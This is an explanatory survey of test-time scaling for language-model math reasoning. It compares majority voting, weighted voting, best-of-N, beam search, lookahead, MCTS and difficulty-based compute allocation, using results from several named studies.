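When many answers are possible, the right one can win with far less than half of the votes. Bay and Yearick studied 256 solutions to each MATH500 problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model that is right on about 27% of single attempts. Voting levelled off at 45% accuracy, although 88% of the problems had at least one correct solution. Only 20% of the problems had the right answer in more than half of their solutions. So more than half of voting's successes came from problems that the model usually got wrong, but where no single wrong answer got as many votes as the right one.

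The gap was smaller on easier problems. Using the 10,000 samples per problem from Brown and colleagues, Bay and Yearick found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had 77% accuracy per attempt on GSM8K, 87% with voting and 100% coverage. For the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the figures were 93%, 97% and 100%. The stronger generator was thus more accurate with voting but gained less from it, 4 percentage points compared with 10.

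Bay and Yearick suggest sampling roughly as many solutions as the "effective number of answers", which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared answer probabilities. The median effective number on MATH500 was about 13, yet voting took about 64 samples to level off. Voting takes far more samples when the top two answers are almost equally likely. If their probabilities are 0.32 and 0.30, the effective number is at most about 5, but it takes around 6,200 samples for the more common answer to win the vote 98% of the time. A better rule is to stop sampling once the gap between the leading answers is larger than chance would explain.

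A verifier can raise the limit through weighted voting, where each answer's share of the total approaches a value proportional to p(a) times the average score of the solutions that reach it. If a wrong answer turns up in 40% of solutions and the right one in 10%, the right one wins in the long run only if its solutions score more than four times as high on average. The trigonometry problem above has a success rate of 0.1%, so if any wrong answer was common, the ratio of average scores would probably have to be in the hundreds.

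Best-of-N needs only one correct solution, as long as that solution gets the top score. With a perfect verifier, its accuracy would equal coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the N samples. Real verifiers fall short of this because they accept some wrong solutions. Best-of-N fails whenever a wrong solution gets the top score, even if every other solution is correct.

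### Adding a small verifier to the vote

Reasoning models raise the baseline a verifier has to beat, because voting over their answers is already accurate. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) tested selection methods on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model. The verifier was a 1.5B model that scores a whole solution in a single pass, so it is an ORM. Its input is only the final written solution, without the long chain of thought before it.

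Besides best-of-N and weighted voting, the study tried pessimistic verification, which averages the scores for each answer and subtracts a penalty for having few votes:

- score of answer a = average verifier score − α × ln N / (nₐ + 1)

Here nₐ is the number of solutions with answer a, and α was 0.5 in the study. In the four-solution example, with the last scores, the penalty is 0.35 for a single vote and 0.23 for two. The totals are 0.62 for 18, 0.45 for 24 and 0.39 for 20, so this rule picks 18, while weighted voting picks 20. The penalty for a single vote is much larger in a large batch. With 32 solutions, it is 0.87, while the penalty for 16 votes is only 0.10. If the scores run from 0 to 1, an answer with a single vote can then hardly ever win.

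The table gives accuracy with 32 solutions per problem. AIME is an American high-school contest, LiveBench Math is a mixed set of mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Majority voting | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Best-of-N | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
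| Weighted voting | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

Most of the improvement over a single solution comes from voting. The verifier alone is less accurate than voting on all three mathematics sets, and best-of-N became less accurate on AIME 2024 as the number of solutions grew. Adding the verifier to voting raises accuracy by 0.5 to 2.5 points.

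Those gains are small, and the published margins of error, 0.6 points at most, understate the uncertainty in the AIME figures. They account for variation in the solutions the model sampled but not for the choice of problems. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so 2.5 points is less than one problem. The better evidence that these methods help is that weighted voting and pessimistic verification both beat plain voting on all four benchmarks, and on AIME they did so with generators of 1.5B, 7B and 14B parameters.

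The combined methods are more accurate than majority voting and use practically the same amount of computation. On AIME 2025, scoring 32 solutions took 2% of the computation needed to write them, less than writing one more solution would take. On one H100 graphics processor, writing the solutions took 1,434 seconds and scoring them took 1.66 seconds.

The study also compared its small verifier with Heimdall, a 32B generative verifier. Checking each of 32 solutions once with Heimdall took over 50% more computation than writing them. For the same total time on AIME 2025, combining voting with the small verifier was up to 15.3% more accurate than combining it with Heimdall. With two written checks per solution, Heimdall became more accurate only when the time budget exceeded about 22 minutes per problem, which agrees with the results of Singhi and colleagues.

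### Scoring the candidates together

The verifiers above score each solution separately, and a fixed formula then accounts for agreement among the solutions. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, instead train a verifier that can learn how much agreement should count. Their Multi-Sequence Verifier (MSV) is a single neural-network layer. It takes the generator's internal representations of the final answers of all N solutions, along with the share of solutions that agree with each one, and predicts the probability that each answer is correct. Like the small verifier in the previous study, it does not score steps.

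The team trained MSV on 64 solutions to each of 224 problems, all written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. On 134 problems from the AMC 12, another American contest, choosing from 64 solutions with MSV gave 58.7% accuracy, compared with 55.2% for the best competing method, best-of-N with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The difference is about five problems, but MSV also improved selection among 64 solutions from three other small generators. When the researchers trained the same network to process one solution at a time, its probability estimates were no better than those of a much simpler probe, so the benefit comes from processing the candidates together.

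MSV also depends less on correctly matching equal answers. Any voting method needs a program to identify answers such as 1/2 and 0.5 as equal, and such programs make mistakes, particularly outside mathematics. Kim and colleagues replaced their symbolic checker with one that was 89.4% accurate. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, weighted voting with the probe's scores fell from 32.1% to 30.1%, while MSV, retrained with the worse checker, fell from 34.8% to 34.4%.

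GenSelect also compares candidates, by showing them all to a language model and asking it to choose one. With 16 solutions, MSV was more accurate than GenSelect on all five benchmarks, scoring 46.2% against 35.6% on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024. MSV took 0.006 seconds per problem, while GenSelect took about 130 seconds. However, GenSelect's judge was the same 1.5B model that had written the solutions, and a stronger judge might have chosen much better.

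MSV's advantage is consistent only with 16 or more solutions. MSV also requires access to the generator's internal representations, which companies that sell a model through an online service usually do not provide.

The same experiments seem to contradict the case for combining a verifier with votes. Majority voting did worst on every benchmark, and weighting votes by the PRM's scores was less accurate on all of them than choosing the solution the PRM scored highest. The most likely reason is the difference in generators. The 32B model in the earlier study was right on 52% to 67% of single attempts and could write up to 16,000 tokens, so its most common answer was usually correct. Kim and colleagues used a 1.5B model with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and its average accuracy on Omni-MATH was only about 25%. On one Omni-MATH problem, only one of 16 solutions was correct. The probe ranked it first,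 but weighted voting rejected it because it had only one vote. The verifiers also differed, so the comparison cannot show how much of the contradiction is due to the generators.

Weighted voting is therefore a sensible default for a generator that is usually right, while best-of-N is more useful when correct answers are rare and the verifier is good. Both studies used generators with 32B parameters or fewer, so their results may not apply to the strongest current models. Comparing the rules takes little compute, because a developer can save one batch of solutions and step scores for problems with known answers and apply every rule to it.

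## Searching one step at a time

Reranking uses computation on solutions that went wrong early, because the generator still finishes them. A stepwise search prunes them earlier, but it has to rely on scores for partial solutions. The main algorithms are beam search, lookahead and Monte Carlo tree search, and they differ mostly in how far the generator continues a solution before the search uses the verifier's score.

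### Beam search

Beam search holds N partial solutions at a time and continues each survivor in M ways.

1. The generator writes N first steps.
2. The PRM scores each partial solution.
3. The program keeps the N/M partial solutions with the highest scores and deletes the rest.
4. The generator writes M next steps for each survivor, which brings the number back to N.
5. The program repeats from 2 until the solutions are complete, then picks one by its score or by weighted voting.

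The table traces a search with N = 4 and M = 2 on the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0. The scores are invented.

| Round | Partial solution | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A. (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 | 0.92 | Yes |
| 1 | B. x = (x² + 6)/5 | 0.50 | No |
| 1 | C. x = (5 ± √(25 − 24))/2 | 0.88 | Yes |
| 1 | D. (x + 2)(x + 3) = 0 | 0.06 | No |
| 2 | A, then x = 2 or x = 3 | 0.97 | Yes |
| 2 | A, then x = −2 or x = −3 | 0.05 | No |
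| 2 | C, then x = 3 or x = 2 | 0.95 | Yes |
| 2 | C, then x = 6 or x = 4 | 0.04 | No |

The generator wrote eight steps, the same number it would need for four independent two-step solutions. But the solutions in round 2 all build on two first steps instead of four, so the search has less variety to choose from.

A small scoring error can make a search discard the right answer. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Supervised Value Models for Enhancing Mathematical Problem-Solving Capabilities of Large Language Models*, show this with a GSM8K problem about a triathlon. Jon finishes in 170 minutes and beats James by 10, so James takes 180. Among four candidate steps, a PRM gave 0.657 and 0.648 to the two that correctly had James taking longer, and 0.710 and 0.661 to the two that subtracted the 10 minutes and got 160. A search that keeps two of the four would delete both correct steps,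 the better of which scored only 0.004 below the cutoff, and would then answer 39 minutes for James's run instead of 59. Best-of-4 would have completed all four solutions before choosing one.

Lee and colleagues blame the training labels. Automatic labelling marks a whole step as wrong if no sampled continuation from it succeeds, even when only its last few words contain the error, so the PRM learns to undervalue steps that begin well. Their alternative verifier learns to estimate the chance of success at every token. In its own search on the triathlon problem, it scored the correct step 0.777 and every wrong step 0.448 or lower. Lee and colleagues chose this example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often a PRM makes such mistakes.

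### Lookahead

Lookahead gives the verifier more text to judge.

1. The generator writes N candidate steps, as in beam search.
2. It continues each candidate for up to k further steps.
3. The PRM scores the partial solution at the end of those extra steps, and the candidate receives that score.
4. The program throws the extra steps away and keeps the N/M best candidates.
5. The generator writes M next steps for each survivor, and the program repeats from 2.

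With k = 0, this is ordinary beam search. In the quadratic example, the continuation of A soon reaches the roots, while the continuation of B may still be moving terms around two steps later. A value function has to predict this difference from the first step, and lookahead replaces part of that prediction with actual text. But a single continuation is only one sample, so a good step can score low if the generator happens to continue it badly.

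Each candidate now requires generating k + 1 steps instead of one, so Snell and colleagues count lookahead as N(k + 1) samples. With a budget of 64 samples and k = 3, N can be at most 16.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) extends candidates all the way to an answer. It also keeps every partial solution in a tree, so it can return to a branch it passed over earlier.

1. Select: starting from the problem, the program follows the most promising branch at each fork until it reaches a partial solution that has no continuations yet.
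2. Expand: the generator writes several next steps for that partial solution.
3. Roll out: the generator completes the solution from one of the new steps, and the PRM scores the result.
4. Back up: the program includes this score in the average of every step on the path and adds one to each step's visit count.
5. The program repeats from 1 until the budget runs out, then returns a finished solution.

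To choose a branch, the program usually adds a bonus for branches it has rarely visited:

- branch value = average score + c × √(ln(visits to the fork) / visits to the branch)

Suppose a program has visited a fork 10 times, taking branch A on 7 visits with an average score of 0.70 and branch B on 3 with an average of 0.60. With c = 0.5, the values are 0.99 for A and 1.04 for B, so the program tries B again. If the new rollout scores 0.90, B's average rises to 0.675. With c = 0.1, the program would have chosen A instead, because B's bonus would have been too small to make up for its lower average.

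In this version, the PRM scores only finished solutions, so the search never depends on scores for partial solutions. But generating so many endings takes a lot of compute, and the rollouts are hard to run in parallel because each selection depends on the scores of earlier rollouts.

Greedy best-first search also keeps the whole tree but doesn't use rollouts. It always extends the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree and stops at the first complete solution.

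### Tokens, verifier calls and waiting

For solutions of ten steps and N = 8, the procedures above imply these costs:

| Method | Steps written | Verifier calls | Pauses for scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 80 | 8 | 1 |
| Beam search | 80 | 80 | 10 |
| Lookahead, k = 3 | 272 | 80 | 10 |
| Lookahead to the end | 440 | 80 | 10 |

The N(k + 1) rule would give 320 steps for k = 3, but the exact figure is lower because candidates near the end have fewer than three steps left.

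Beam search generates as many tokens as best-of-N, but it takes longer in practice for the reasons shown in the other two columns. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (Jeong, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) timed beam search on a single A100 GPU with a 7B generator and a 7B PRM. Generation took about 2.3 times as long as verification, and other work took about 7% of the total, which leaves roughly 28% for the verifier. A small verifier that reads each finished solution once, like the one in the *Discriminative Verification* study, needs far less compute.

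The pauses can add even more time. The program can't choose which candidates to keep until the slowest one finishes its step, so the shorter ones wait. With a 3B generator and beams of 4 and 8, the median waiting time ranged from about 20% to 55% of the run and was higher for harder problem sets.

A system can avoid waiting by extending every candidate as soon as it finishes a step, before the search selects which candidates to keep. Jeong and colleagues found that, with a beam of 4, this speculation raised the number of candidates in progress from about three to six per request and required two to three times as many verifier calls. It helped when the processor was lightly loaded, but was slower than waiting when more than eight requests ran at once.

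Their own system, SpecScale, stops extending a candidate once enough others have beaten its score, and groups verifier calls into batches. It also avoids reprocessing the opening words that candidates share, which made up 25–50% of the generated tokens. On MATH with a beam of 8, it produced 1.4 to 1.5 times as many tokens per second as ordinary beam search, and its accuracy on three problem sets stayed within 1.4 points of ordinary beam search's.

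Beam search improves on a single attempt. In the same study, a beam of 8 raised a 3B model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 60.6% to 76.2%, not far below the 80.3% of a 32B model from the same family. But a single attempt is a weak baseline. Best-of-8 is a fairer comparison because it generates about as much text as this search and is simpler to run.

### A comparison on 23 problem sets

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compares tree search with best-of-8. The generator was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the verifier was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a PRM trained on GSM8K and MATH. The paper tests both methods on 22 established sets of mathematics problems and on AIME 2025. The accuracy figures below are averages over the 23 sets.

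| Method | Accuracy | Generated tokens (best-of-8 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, last score | 72.7% | 1 |
| Majority voting, 8 solutions | 71.4% | 1 |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 0.7 |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 2.3 |
| Beam search, two versions | 71.8–71.9% | 2.5–2.6 |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 10.9 |
| Greedy best-first search, two versions | 46.0–48.1% | 8.0–8.3 |

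Greedy search keeps only the best candidate after each step. One version of beam search ranks candidates by their latest score, and the other ranks them by the sum of their scores. Both versions keep four partial solutions and write six continuations for each, which makes 24 candidates per step. Jeong and colleagues use "a beam of 4" to mean four candidates per step, so two searches described in the same words can differ sixfold in the number of candidates they generate at each step.

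No search beat best-of-8, although most generated far more text. Beam search and MCTS were not significantly worse either. Two of the test sets appear, from their percentages, to contain only 14 questions each, so one question in either set moves the overall average by 0.3 points. On seven other sets, best-of-8 already scored above 93%, which left little room for any search to improve.

MCTS did better than its average suggests. It scored 31.7% on MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions on which best-of-8 scored 74.0%, and the paper doesn't explain the low score. If we leave out that set, the averages are 73.0% for MCTS and 72.6% for best-of-8. MCTS also solved three more problems than best-of-8 on each of the two AIME sets. But it used about 11 times as many tokens, and best-of-N would probably have improved somewhat with that many tokens.

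Greedy best-first search failed mainly because it often didn't finish, reaching a final answer on only 53–57% of problems. When a partial solution's score drops slightly, the search switches to an older one elsewhere in the tree, so it can keep jumping back without completing anything. One of the two versions was meant to favour deeper partial solutions, but its formula, as printed, multiplies the score by the number of levels remaining, which favours shallow ones.

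The experiment also helps settle how to combine step scores into a solution score. With best-of-8, the last score reached 72.7%, the minimum 72.2%, the average 72.1% and the product 72.0%, with no significant differences among them. Summing the scores did clearly worse, at 67.6%, because a sum rewards solutions for having more steps. Taking the highest step score gave 68.8%.

### Are early step scores reliable enough?

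Cinquin and colleagues conclude that the PRM is the weak part. At least one of the eight sampled solutions was correct on 79.8% of problems, so the generator often produced a right answer that the PRM didn't rank highest. Letting the PRM choose from 20 candidates per step instead of 6 didn't raise greedy search's accuracy.

They also tried to maximise the PRM's score more efficiently. Their algorithm stops sampling next steps when the expected improvement is no longer worth the cost. With m for the best score so far, f for the uncertain score of the next sample and c for a chosen cost, the rule is:

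- sample again if the average of max(0, f − m) is greater than c

Suppose the best score is 0.90 and the next sample has a 10% chance of scoring 0.98 and otherwise brings no improvement. The expected gain is 0.008, so the search stops if c is 0.05. The program estimates the distribution of f from the scores it has seen at that point. This method would suit a PRM whose scores rank steps by their true value. The method reached 70.5% with a fixed c and 71.4% with a c that rose during the search, both significantly below best-of-8.

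The researchers then measured how well the scores at each depth predicted a correct final answer. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. They take this as evidence that the PRM is less reliable for early steps.

The fall is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a perfect value function would show one. If every partial solution had a 60% chance of success after its first step, perfect scores would all be 0.60 and would not correlate with the final results. Separating the verifier's mistakes from real uncertainty about the ending would require comparing scores with success rates over many continuations, as in the test described earlier. Cinquin and colleagues' comparison between problem sets is stronger evidence. The scores predicted correctness better on GSM8K and MATH, where the PRM was trained, than on the other sets, and this difference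 persisted until about 30 steps from the end.

Tied scores may also be part of the problem. Jeong and colleagues used the same PRM and found that it gave a large share of steps the maximum score of 1.0, even when a 3B model was attempting olympiad problems. If several candidates score 1.0, the search has to choose between them arbitrarily, and scoring every step adds computation without helping it choose.

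Cinquin and colleagues tested only one generator and one PRM. They expect other PRMs with the same weaknesses to give similar results.

### Scoring a step by what follows it

*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) provides a wider test and a counterexample. It compares best-of-8 with greedy search over eight candidates per step on six mathematics sets, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the generator. The six existing PRMs tested with both methods all scored lower with greedy search than with best-of-8, by 0.2 to 3.9 points. Cinquin and colleagues' PRM, one of the six, fell from 48.0% to 46.8%. The failure therefore extends beyond a single pair of models, at least for greedy search.

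The researchers' own verifier, GPRM, improved when it guided the search. GPRM reads the problem, the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, the current step and the steps that come afterwards. It then writes an analysis that ends in "correct" or "incorrect". To use it in a search, the generator has to complete every candidate first:

1. The generator writes eight complete continuations of the partial solution.
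2. GPRM judges the next step of each one in the light of everything that follows it.
3. The program adds a step judged correct to the solution and discards the rest of the text.
4. The program repeats from 1 until the solution reaches an answer.

This is lookahead to the end, except that the verifier judges the original step instead of the point where the continuation finishes. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of the later steps by running a 4B version of GPRM with and without them. The token counts include what the verifier reads and writes.

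| Method | Later steps visible? | Accuracy | Tokens per problem | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | No | 47.8% | 140,442 | 15.5 |
| Best-of-8 | Yes | 50.0% | 162,755 | 18.7 |
| Guided search | No | 48.6% | 152,327 | 17.7 |
| Guided search | Yes | 55.0% | 261,532 | 25.2 |

Guided search beat best-of-8 by 5 points when GPRM was given the later steps, but by less than 1 point when it wasn't. The larger gain took 61% more tokens and 35% more time.

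Most of the 5-point gain came from AMC 2023, a set of 40 contest problems. In the main results for the 4B model, accuracy on this set rose from 63.0% with best-of-8 to 85.0% with guided search. The average across the other five sets rose by only 1.7 points, and accuracy on MATH fell from 82.6% to 80.0%. GPRM's developers also ran the test themselves. The result is promising, but it needs repeating on more problems before anyone can treat 5 points as a typical gain.

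However, the other experiments give the idea some support. In Cinquin and colleagues' study, MCTS had the best average rank of the tree searches, and it was the one that used the PRM's scores only for finished solutions. Both results suggest that a search does better when the verifier's score reflects how a step turns out.

### Tree search with a large budget

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion about search in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*. They compared methods on MATH-500 and on problems from the human-labelled set that Lightman and colleagues published. As the generation budget grew, MCTS was the most accurate, followed by beam search, best-of-N and majority voting. When they plotted accuracy against running time, best-of-N led at first and MCTS overtook it later. They report these comparisons as curves and don't give their MCTS settings, so it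 is hard to tell how large the advantage was or to reproduce it.

The title's claim about code rests on a different experiment, which used PRMs only to rerank finished programs. A 7B coding model generated eight programs per problem for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Reranking with a PRM trained on mathematics raised accuracy from 14.2% to 22.6%, while a PRM trained on code raised it to 18.7%. This is good evidence that a mathematics PRM can rerank programs, but it doesn't show that the PRM could guide a search through unfinished ones.

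Other work also finds that search needs a reasonably large budget. OpenReasoner, an open-source project for reasoning with PRMs, reports that best-of-N did better than beam search below a budget of 16. Beam search matched it as the budget grew and could do better above 32 when the program used the last step's score. Snell and colleagues found that the choice also depends on the problem's difficulty. Results for MCTS are mixed. According to Lee and colleagues, several earlier studies found it generally weaker than beam search, the reverse of Chen and colleagues' order.

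### Why the results differ

The three main comparisons differ in more than the search algorithm.

| | Cinquin and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 7B, scores in one pass | 4B or 14B, writes an analysis and sees later steps | 0.5B to 72B PRMs, score in one pass |
| Test problems | 23 sets, mostly unlike the PRM's training data | 6 sets | Similar to the PRM's training data |
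| Best-of-N baseline | N = 8 throughout | N = 8 throughout | N grows with the budget |
| Costs reported | Generator's tokens | All tokens, and seconds | Generation budget, and hours |
| Best method | Best-of-8, level with beam search and MCTS | Guided search | MCTS, if the budget is large |

The verifier is the most likely reason Zhang and colleagues got a different result. In a control experiment, they hid the later steps from GPRM and changed nothing else, and guided search lost most of its advantage.

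Chen and colleagues' result is harder to explain. Their test problems resembled the training data, which probably helped, since Cinquin and colleagues found that scores were more reliable on such problems. But even on MATH, which Cinquin and colleagues' PRM had trained on, MCTS beat best-of-8 by only 0.9 points, and beam search was more than a point behind. Chen and colleagues also trained PRMs as large as 72B, and a larger verifier may have given better guidance. A shortage of compute can't explain why MCTS failed to win in Cinquin and colleagues' experiment, because it generated 11 times as much text as the competing method.

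Both of the other studies give search an advantage because they keep the baseline fixed however many tokens the search uses. In Cinquin and colleagues' experiment, the generator could have written about 20 complete solutions with the tokens that beam search used, and about 87 with those that MCTS used. Zhang and colleagues' guided search used as many tokens as best-of-13 would have with the same verifier. Giving the baseline five more solutions seems unlikely to add 5 points, but nobody has tested this. The search also produces many finished solutions along the way, as many as 80 for a ten-step problem, and then discards them. Reranking those solutions would be a stronger baseline.

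Which search methods seem practical depends on how a study counts verification. GPRM used about 19,000 tokens to check one solution in another of Zhang and colleagues' tests, so verification must account for most of the 162,755 tokens used by best-of-8. Completing every candidate added only 72% to the tokens used by guided search because the total was already so large. With a single-pass PRM, which generates no text, almost all the tokens come from the generator, and completing every candidate of a ten-step solution would multiply token use by about 5.5. Zhang and colleagues' modest increase therefore applies only to verifiers that already use many tokens.

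## Dividing the compute budget by problem difficulty

Comparisons of search methods usually apply the same method and budget to every problem in a test set. The averages can hide opposite effects, because search may help on hard problems and hurt on easy ones. A system that could tell hard problems from easy ones in advance could use search only where it helps.

### Choosing a strategy for each problem

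Take a budget of 16 solutions and two problems, with these invented chances of a right answer:

| Method | Easy problem | Hard problem | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.575 |
| Beam search | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.625 |
| The better method for each | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.650 |

Snell and colleagues put this choice in general terms. Let q be a problem, N the generation budget and θ a strategy, meaning a method together with its settings. The compute-optimal strategy is then:

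- θ*(q, N) = the θ with the highest Pr(final answer to q is right, given θ and N)

The formula takes N as given, so it decides how to spend a budget and not how large the budget should be. Nobody can compute θ* exactly for a new problem, because that would require knowing the right answer. Snell and colleagues therefore approximated it by grouping problems of similar difficulty:

1. They sampled 2,048 solutions to each problem and recorded the share that were right.
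2. They ranked the problems by this share and cut the ranking into five equal bins.
3. For each bin and budget, they found the strategy that did best on half of the bin's problems and measured its accuracy on the other half. They then swapped the halves and averaged the results.

Difficulty here depends on both the problem and the generator, since a stronger model would rank the problems differently. These bins predicted the effect of extra compute better than the difficulty labels that come with MATH.

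Step 1 still relies on the correct answers, and this version is called oracle difficulty. A second version, called predicted difficulty, replaces the true success rate with the PRM's average score.

### Where beam search helped

The generator was PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, and the test set was MATH500. A PRM trained on the human step labels from Lightman and colleagues was easy to exploit, and even best-of-N found wrong solutions that the PRM scored highly. The team suspects that the labels transferred badly because they rate GPT-4's solutions, which differ from PaLM 2's.

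To train a replacement PRM, Snell and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to each training question from PaLM 2 itself and continued each solution 16 times from every step. The new PRM beat an ORM at best-of-N, and its lead grew with N. This is surprising because they used only the PRM's last score, as one would with an ORM. They suggest that training on every step helps the model represent solutions better internally, even if most of the step scores are not used later.

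They then compared best-of-N with beam search and lookahead search at budgets of up to 256 solutions. Beam search generated either 4 or √N continuations for each partial solution it kept, and lookahead search scored a step after generating one or three further steps. All methods used weighted voting to select the final answer.

At small budgets, beam search clearly beat best-of-N. Its lead shrank as the budget grew, and at the largest budgets it often fell behind. Lookahead search generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget, because its extra steps used up samples.

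Difficulty explains much of this pattern. On the two easiest of the five bins, beam search lost accuracy as the budget rose from 4 to 256, while best-of-N did not. On the third and fourth bins, beam search was consistently better than best-of-N. No method made much progress on the hardest bin.

Some searches found solutions that the PRM overrated, including some that ended in repetitive steps adding almost nothing and others that were only one or two steps long. The researchers' intuition is that the PRM already judges most solutions to easy problems correctly, so a stronger search mainly finds its remaining mistakes. On harder problems, the generator seldom reaches the right answer unaided, so the benefit of guidance outweighs the harm from those mistakes. The results by difficulty bin are consistent with this explanation.

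Picking the better of best-of-N and beam search for each difficulty bin nearly beat best-of-64 with only 16 solutions, a fourfold reduction in compute. This is the top of the two-to-fourfold range given in the paper's discussion, although the abstract reports a reduction of more than fourfold. At larger budgets, the benefit shrank when the bins were based on the PRM's scores but persisted when they were based on oracle difficulty.

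### Revising an answer instead of starting again

A generator can also use its compute budget to correct its earlier attempts. Prompting alone seldom makes a model correct itself well, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2 to do so. Each training example showed up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. For the last wrong answer, they chose the one whose text most resembled the right answer, so that the model would learn to edit an attempt rather than ignore it.

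The share of right answers rose gradually along a chain of revisions, even past the four used in training. But the model had been trained only to revise wrong answers, and it changed about 38% of right answers into wrong ones. The team therefore had to select from all the answers in a chain instead of taking the last one. The PRM worked less well on revised solutions than on ordinary ones, so they trained a separate ORM to make this choice.

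With this selection, N sequential revisions did slightly better than N independent attempts. The best mix of the two depended on difficulty. At a budget of 128, a single long chain of revisions worked best on easy problems, while several shorter chains worked best on hard ones. This may be because a first attempt at an easy problem usually needs only a small repair, whereas a hard problem may need a different approach.

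Choosing the mixture by difficulty with 64 samples beat best-of-256, again a fourfold saving in computation. The method doesn't necessarily save time, because the model must finish each revision before starting the next, while independent attempts can run in parallel. It was also sensitive to training. When the team trained the revision model further on its own successful chains, longer chains made its answers substantially worse.

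### A small model with more samples, or a larger model

The compute used for extra samples could instead go toward training a larger model. Snell and colleagues compared PaLM 2-S* with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered each question once.

A model with P parameters needs roughly 6P operations for each token of pretraining and 2P for each token it generates. Making it F times larger multiplies both costs by F. Let R be the number of tokens the model will generate in use, divided by the number it was trained on. For the same total cost, the small model can multiply its generation by:

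- k = F + 3(F − 1)/R

With F = 14, this gives about 258 samples per question when R is 0.16, 63 when R is 0.79 and 16 when R is 22. The number falls as the model answers more questions, because the compute saved by avoiding the larger training run is divided among all of them.

The small model generally did better on easy and medium problems or when R was low, while the larger model did better on hard problems or when R was high. The conference version, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective Than Scaling Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports that with revisions, the small model's accuracy ranged from 27.8% above the large model's to 37.2% below it, in relative terms. With PRM search, it ranged from 19.1% above to 52.9% below, so PRM search was the weaker substitute for a larger model in this comparison.

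That version also counts the verifier, which doubles the compute per sample. Its formula adds verifier compute for the larger model too, although that model answers only once and doesn't need a verifier. Without this addition, the small model could draw only about 9 samples under the heaviest load instead of about 16, which strengthens the case for the larger model there. The comparison also favours the small model throughout because its strategy was selected with oracle difficulty and the larger model got only one attempt.

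### The cost of measuring difficulty

The fourfold saving excludes the 2,048 solutions used to estimate each problem's difficulty. Using 16 solutions instead of 64 saves 48, but the estimate brings the total to 2,064, about 32 times as many as best-of-64 uses. Snell and colleagues acknowledge the omission and call the extra compute problematic for practical use. The estimate would reduce total compute only if the same problem came up at least 43 times, and a system could store the answer to a problem that recurs that often.

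A smaller pilot would save compute, but a few samples give a poor estimate of a problem's success rate. The resulting error is easy to calculate when difficulty levels have fixed thresholds. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) call a problem hard if the generator solves it less than 10% of the time, medium from 10% to 50%, and easy from 50% up. They prefer these levels to five equal-sized bins because most problems are easy for strong generators. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct solves 76.2% of the MATH500 problems more than 80% of the time, so at least three of its five bins would contain only such problems.

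The table gives the probability that a pilot places a problem at each level, assuming the program can tell which pilot solutions are right.

| True success rate | Samples | Judged hard | Judged medium | Judged easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (hard) | 4 | 81% | 17% | 1% |
| 5% (hard) | 8 | 66% | 34% | 0% |
| 30% (medium) | 4 | 24% | 41% | 35% |
| 30% (medium) | 8 | 6% | 75% | 19% |
| 60% (easy) | 4 | 3% | 15% | 82% |
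| 60% (easy) | 8 | 0% | 17% | 83% |

Four samples misplace the medium problem 59% of the time. Eight samples reduce this to 25%, but they misplace the hard problem more often than four do, because a single success out of eight gives an estimate of 12.5%, which is over the threshold.

Errors at this rate can cancel the benefit of adapting. If the system in the invented two-problem example picks the wrong method a quarter of the time, its average accuracy is 0.625, the same as using beam search on both problems. The pilot also uses eight samples, which is half of a budget of 16. Best-of-N can keep the pilot's solutions as candidates, but beam search could reuse little more than their opening steps.

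A real pilot can also err because it must rely on the verifier to judge which solutions are right. But a score between 0 and 1 carries more information than a right-or-wrong mark, so a pilot with an accurate verifier could need fewer samples than the table suggests. Snell and colleagues propose avoiding the pilot by training a model to predict difficulty from the question.

### Other generators and other PRMs

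PaLM 2-S* was a single generator that had a PRM trained on its own solutions, but most developers use a PRM that someone else trained on another model's output. Liu and colleagues studied this more common situation with seven open PRMs (1.5B to 72B parameters) and generators from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 (0.5B to 72B). They add the PRM to the compute-optimal formula as a third input because its scores determine which partial solutions a search extends.

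The choice of PRM made a large difference. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, search guided by the Skywork or Qwen PRMs kept improving as the budget grew from 4 to 256. Search guided by Math-Shepherd or either of the two RLHFlow PRMs did worse than majority voting, and those PRMs usually worked better with best-of-N. In one example, an RLHFlow PRM gave high scores to short solutions and led the search to a wrong answer, while the other RLHFlow PRM led the same generator to a correct answer with more tokens.

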